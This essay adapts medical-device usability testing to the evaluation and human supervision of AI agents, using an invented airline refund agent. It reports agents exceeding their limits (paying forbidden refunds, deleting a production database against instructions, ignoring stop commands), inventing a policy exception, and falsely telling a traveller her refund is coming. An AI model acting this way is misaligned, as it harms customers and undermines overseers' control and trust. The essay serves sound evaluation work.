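Human-factors engineers study how people use equipment and how its design leads them to make mistakes. Their tests of medical devices are especially well documented, because someone who misreads a display may injure a patient. Some of their methods also work for AI agents, while others depend on facts about people.

### How a medical device is validated

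The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, describes the process in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It revised this non-binding guidance on 3 August 2026. Research Collective, a consultancy, lists three changes: updated definitions, a revised documentation section, and the removal of a model report. None changes how manufacturers should run the tests. The international standard IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (IEC, 2015), sets out a similar process. A 2020 amendment made corrections but no fundamental changes.

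Manufacturers look for use errors. A use error is something the user does, or fails to do, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user didn't expect. The result must also be able to cause harm, and a device failure can't be its only cause.

The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those that could seriously harm someone if a user does them incorrectly or omits them. The FDA tells manufacturers to identify these tasks by the severity of the harm, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate and many errors appear only when people try the device.

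Formative tests follow while the design can still change. Participants may think aloud, the facilitator may ask questions, and the company's own staff may take part. The last test, called the summative or validation test, uses the finished design and covers every critical task, and the facilitator does not interfere. The FDA does not accept thinking aloud at this stage, because people don't normally do it when they use a device.

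Observers record use errors as well as close calls, in which the user makes a dangerous mistake but recovers before it does harm. Afterwards, an interviewer asks about each one neutrally, with questions such as "How did that happen?" In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to purge an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. They explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the mistake in the next test. Interviews can't replace observation, though, because people sometimes don't notice their errors or can't explain them.

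Finally, the manufacturer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The FDA describes people who have read the warning but still skip the disinfectant wipe before a blood glucose test because "that's just not how I do it". A new design would probably not change their habit, and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection, so the risk is acceptable. A manufacturer can't use this argument for a flaw it could fix, even if it promises a fix in the next version.

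The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. If a problem affects 18% of users, a test with 15 participants has about a 95% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.95). For a problem that affects 5%, the chance is 54%.

The FDA considers this formula's assumptions unrealistic and instead supports its number by citing an experiment by Faulkner, who tested a piece of software on 60 people and then drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but one found only 55%. These figures come from a single product, so 15 is a practical minimum that doesn't guarantee similar results for other products.

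### A rule for borrowing methods

A testing method carries over to AI agents when the assumption behind it also holds for them. For example, the FDA wants a delay between training people and testing them, because people forget. An agent receives its instructions again at the start of each run, so waiting a day would have no effect.

Two of the methods below come from research on pilots. NASA-TLX is a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. In SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the evaluator freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, hides the displays and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The evaluator then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

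| Method | Assumption | Does it hold for an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-task analysis | Some mistakes do serious harm, whoever makes them | Yes |
| Representative sampling | Participants differ as real users do | Not for repeated runs of one model; the evaluator should vary the requests and customers |
| Error classification | Actions reveal what the person intended or overlooked | Partly; the log shows the action but may not show why the agent took it |
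| Cause interviews | The person remembers the event and can say something useful about it | Partly; an answer suggests a cause for the evaluator to test |
| NASA-TLX | The person experienced the demands and can rate them | No good reason to think so |
| SAGAT | With the displays hidden, answers show what the person has in mind | Partly; the agent can usually still read the information |

Critical-task analysis carries over most easily because it examines the consequences of errors. If an airline's agent cancels the wrong booking, the traveller is stranded whether the agent is a clerk or an AI model.

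Error classification needs more adaptation. Evaluators of people often distinguish slips, where the person meant to do the right thing, from mistaken plans and deliberate violations. An evaluator may see in a log that an agent paid a forbidden refund but be unable to tell which of these, if any, it was. IEC 62366-1 can help a manufacturer identify abnormal use, such as deliberate misuse, but it doesn't cover assessing or reducing the risks of such use, which may be what interests an AI evaluator most.

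In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify what happened between the agent and the people it affected, which avoids guessing at intentions. They read 695 incidents from two public databases and derived 12 kinds of failure, such as acting beyond the user's request or failing to stop when told to. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An evaluator can label this purchase as going beyond the request without deciding whether the agent misunderstood.

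Two people independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for the kinds of failure. A check of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over found relevant incidents in 23. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant records, but all 23 fitted the existing categories. The list is therefore a useful starting point for deciding which failures to stage. It can't show which failures are common, because the databases contain only publicly reported ones.

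### A refund agent taken through the process

Suppose the airline wants to validate its agent before letting it pay refunds. All the results in this example are invented.

The evaluator starts with the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. The airline has to define serious harm for itself, since the FDA's definition concerns injury and medical care.

| Task | Possible error | Harm | Critical? |
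|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking | Cancels the wrong one | The traveller can't fly | Yes |
| Decide on a refund | Pays one the policy forbids | The airline loses money, repeatedly if word spreads | Yes |
| Explain the rules | Cites a rule that doesn't exist | The traveller gives up money she is owed | Yes |
| Open the conversation | Greets her by the wrong title | Annoyance | No |

In a formative test, a simulated traveller with a basic fare bought last week asks for a refund because her father is in hospital. The agent grants the refund in 12 of 20 runs. The evaluator copies one of these 12 runs as it stood just before the payment, including the messages, the tool results, the database and the simulated traveller. The evaluator then questions the agent in the copy while the original run continues. The questions never enter the original agent's input, so they can't change what it does.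 SAGAT, which pauses a task to question the person doing it, can't avoid this influence because the person will remember the interruption.

The evaluator can make a fresh copy of the agent for each question, so that no question gives away the answer to another. The copies correctly report a basic fare bought last week. But SAGAT hides the displays so that a pilot must answer from memory, whereas the reservation record is still in the copy's input, and the copy may have looked up the fare only because the evaluator asked. Its answer shows that the information was available, but not that the agent was using it when it decided to pay. Deleting the record would be closer to hiding a display, but would leave the copy with less information than the original had.

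When the evaluator asks why a refund would be justified, most copies mention an exception for family emergencies. The policy contains no such exception. This answer is still only a report, and a model's explanations can be wrong, so she tests it by rerunning the copied conversation in three versions:

| Version | Forbidden refunds |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 of 20 |
| Without the father's illness | 1 of 20 |
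| With a policy that says illness is not an exception | 4 of 20 |

The illness clearly makes a difference. The clearer policy seems to help, but the agent still pays too often.

The FDA's ranking of remedies is also useful for AI agents. The FDA prefers a design that makes the error impossible, then a protective measure such as an alert, and finally warnings and training. For the agent, a sentence in the policy is the weakest remedy because the agent may not follow it. Wang and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The airline therefore changes the refund tool so that it rejects forbidden payments.

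With this change, the tool rejects the payment in a second round of formative runs, but the agent sometimes tells the traveller that her money is on its way. Device makers also have to check whether a fix has introduced a new hazard, and a test that checked only the database would have missed this one. The airline changes the scaffold to show the agent a plain notice when a payment fails.

For the summative test, the evaluator holds the model version, scaffold, tools and policy constant. She uses 600 new requests for forbidden refunds, adds legitimate requests to check whether the agent now refuses everyone, and removes obvious signs of a test. The tool blocks nine attempted payments, which count as close calls and matter because the airline might replace the tool. In two other runs, the agent still promises a refund that will never be paid.

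Two cases in 600 is 0.33%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The FDA doesn't ask device makers to estimate such rates, since 15 people are far too few. Someone evaluating an agent can estimate them, and the airline can then work out roughly how many travellers would receive a false promise each month. The airline should still not accept the risk if an easy remedy remains, such as sending confirmations automatically and only after the tool has made the payment.

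### The person who supervises the agent

All six methods apply directly to a clerk who supervises the agent. Her critical tasks are to notice a wrong action, stop it, and reverse it if she can't stop it in time. Validating these tasks also means testing whether the controls work. Wang and colleagues report that a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, which leaves almost no time to intervene. In another incident, an agent kept deleting emails from an inbox despite repeated commands to stop.

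An evaluator can freeze the clerk's screen and ask her which requests the agent is handling, whether any of them breaks the policy, and what the agent will do next. Afterwards, the clerk can rate her workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. A low rating isn't necessarily a good sign, because she may have found the work easy by not checking anything.

Some researchers want to predict these ratings without human participants. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (*Synthetic TLX*, 2026) had 162 people write emails, shop on a website or question a chatbot, each in an ordinary version and two harder ones. An agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted their ratings. Its predictions were most accurate when it played a human and did the task first, with a correlation of up to 0.834 with the participants' ratings.

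That figure pools all six scales, so a forecaster could do well just by knowing that computer tasks demand more mental than physical effort. The agent correctly forecast that both harder versions would be harder than the ordinary one. But it disagreed with people about which was worse in the email and shopping tasks, although the difference in people's ratings was only marginal for email. A designer choosing between two screens for the clerk needs that comparison to be right. The forecasts may help to spot an obviously tiring design, but people should rate the final candidates.

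It is hard to stay attentive while supervising an agent that is usually right. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on this problem. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little, and it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. *Automation bias* means relying too much on a system's advice, which leads people to miss problems the system doesn't report and to follow wrong advice. Both occur in experts as well as beginners. Practice doesn't eliminate complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

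Most of that research concerned aids for pilots and other operators, so the size of the effect in people who supervise language-model agents is uncertain. More recent evidence is consistent with the effect but weaker. The ten developers who worked on the golf application rarely read the agent's code, but the study didn't vary the agent's reliability, so it can't show that reliability made them less careful. Wang and colleagues also cite a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a fatal 37-minute trip. This is a single case, and it was documented because it ended in a death.

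The airline could test for complacency by giving half its clerks an agent that makes an error in one of every ten drafts and the other half an agent that makes an error in one of every hundred. After several shifts, both groups would receive the same forbidden refund among their drafts. If the second group misses it more often, working with the more reliable agent has made those clerks worse at catching errors. The planted errors have to be rare, because a clerk who finds a mistake every few minutes will stay more alert than she would on an ordinary day.

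If clerks check an agent's drafts less carefully because they trust it more, this could cancel out an improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of its drafts and clerks miss 40% of those errors, so 0.8% of replies are sent with errors. A new version makes errors in only 1% of drafts, but clerks now trust it and miss 90% of them. The share of replies sent with errors rises to 0.9%.

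At a briefing on a companion guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (FDA, 2026), FDA officials discussed software that detects lesions in the gut. If a maker improves the detection without changing the user interface, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary of its human-factors work. The officials stressed that the guidance's categories determine what a company submits, not what it tests. Still, doctors might search less carefully once the software misses fewer lesions, even though the screen looks the same.

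Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

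An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the article still provides a good list of tasks for testing with clerks. Its weakest point is that it relies on people being aware of automation bias. If instructions don't prevent that bias, a warning on the clerk's screen won't be enough, and the evaluator should measure how many planted errors the clerk catches.

### Where the analogy misleads

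One objection to using these methods for agents is that they were developed for participants who change slowly. Nurses change little from one year to the next, but a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times in a year. When a manufacturer modifies a device, the FDA lets it limit the new test to the parts of the device's use that the change affects. That is reasonable if a new connector affects only the tasks that involve the connector. Retraining a model can alter its behaviour anywhere, so the airline would need to repeat the whole summative test for each new version, though agent runs cost much less to repeat than sessions with nurses.

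Agents also fail in ways that people don't. An agent may explain a refund policy correctly and then invent an exception to it a minute later, which an experienced clerk would rarely do. An agent's mistakes can also spread much further. Wang and colleagues mention a faulty access check written by the coding agent of Lovable, an app-building service. The check let in the people it should have blocked, and it ended up in more than 170 apps. A list of errors based on watching clerks would prepare an evaluator badly for either failure, which is a good reason to build the list from agents' logs and incidents.

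A small change of wording can alter an agent's behaviour. People react to wording too, which is why the FDA asks for neutral interview questions, but a clerk is unlikely to change her decision on a refund because someone rephrased a line of the policy. Testing an agent on only one phrasing of each request is therefore not enough. Evaluators should vary the phrasing as a test condition, as device makers do with lighting and noise.

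These objections count against copying the procedures unchanged, but less against the habits behind them, such as recruiting real people and labelling runs by hand. Researchers have already used these methods to find simulated customers that were too cooperative and LLM judges that were too lenient.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison of evaluations with and without human-factors methods, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Chen and colleagues encourage people from other disciplines to help evaluate agents, and expect the field to rediscover some existing ideas. The airline's evaluator can save herself some of that work by identifying what each method assumes about the participant and checking those assumptions first.
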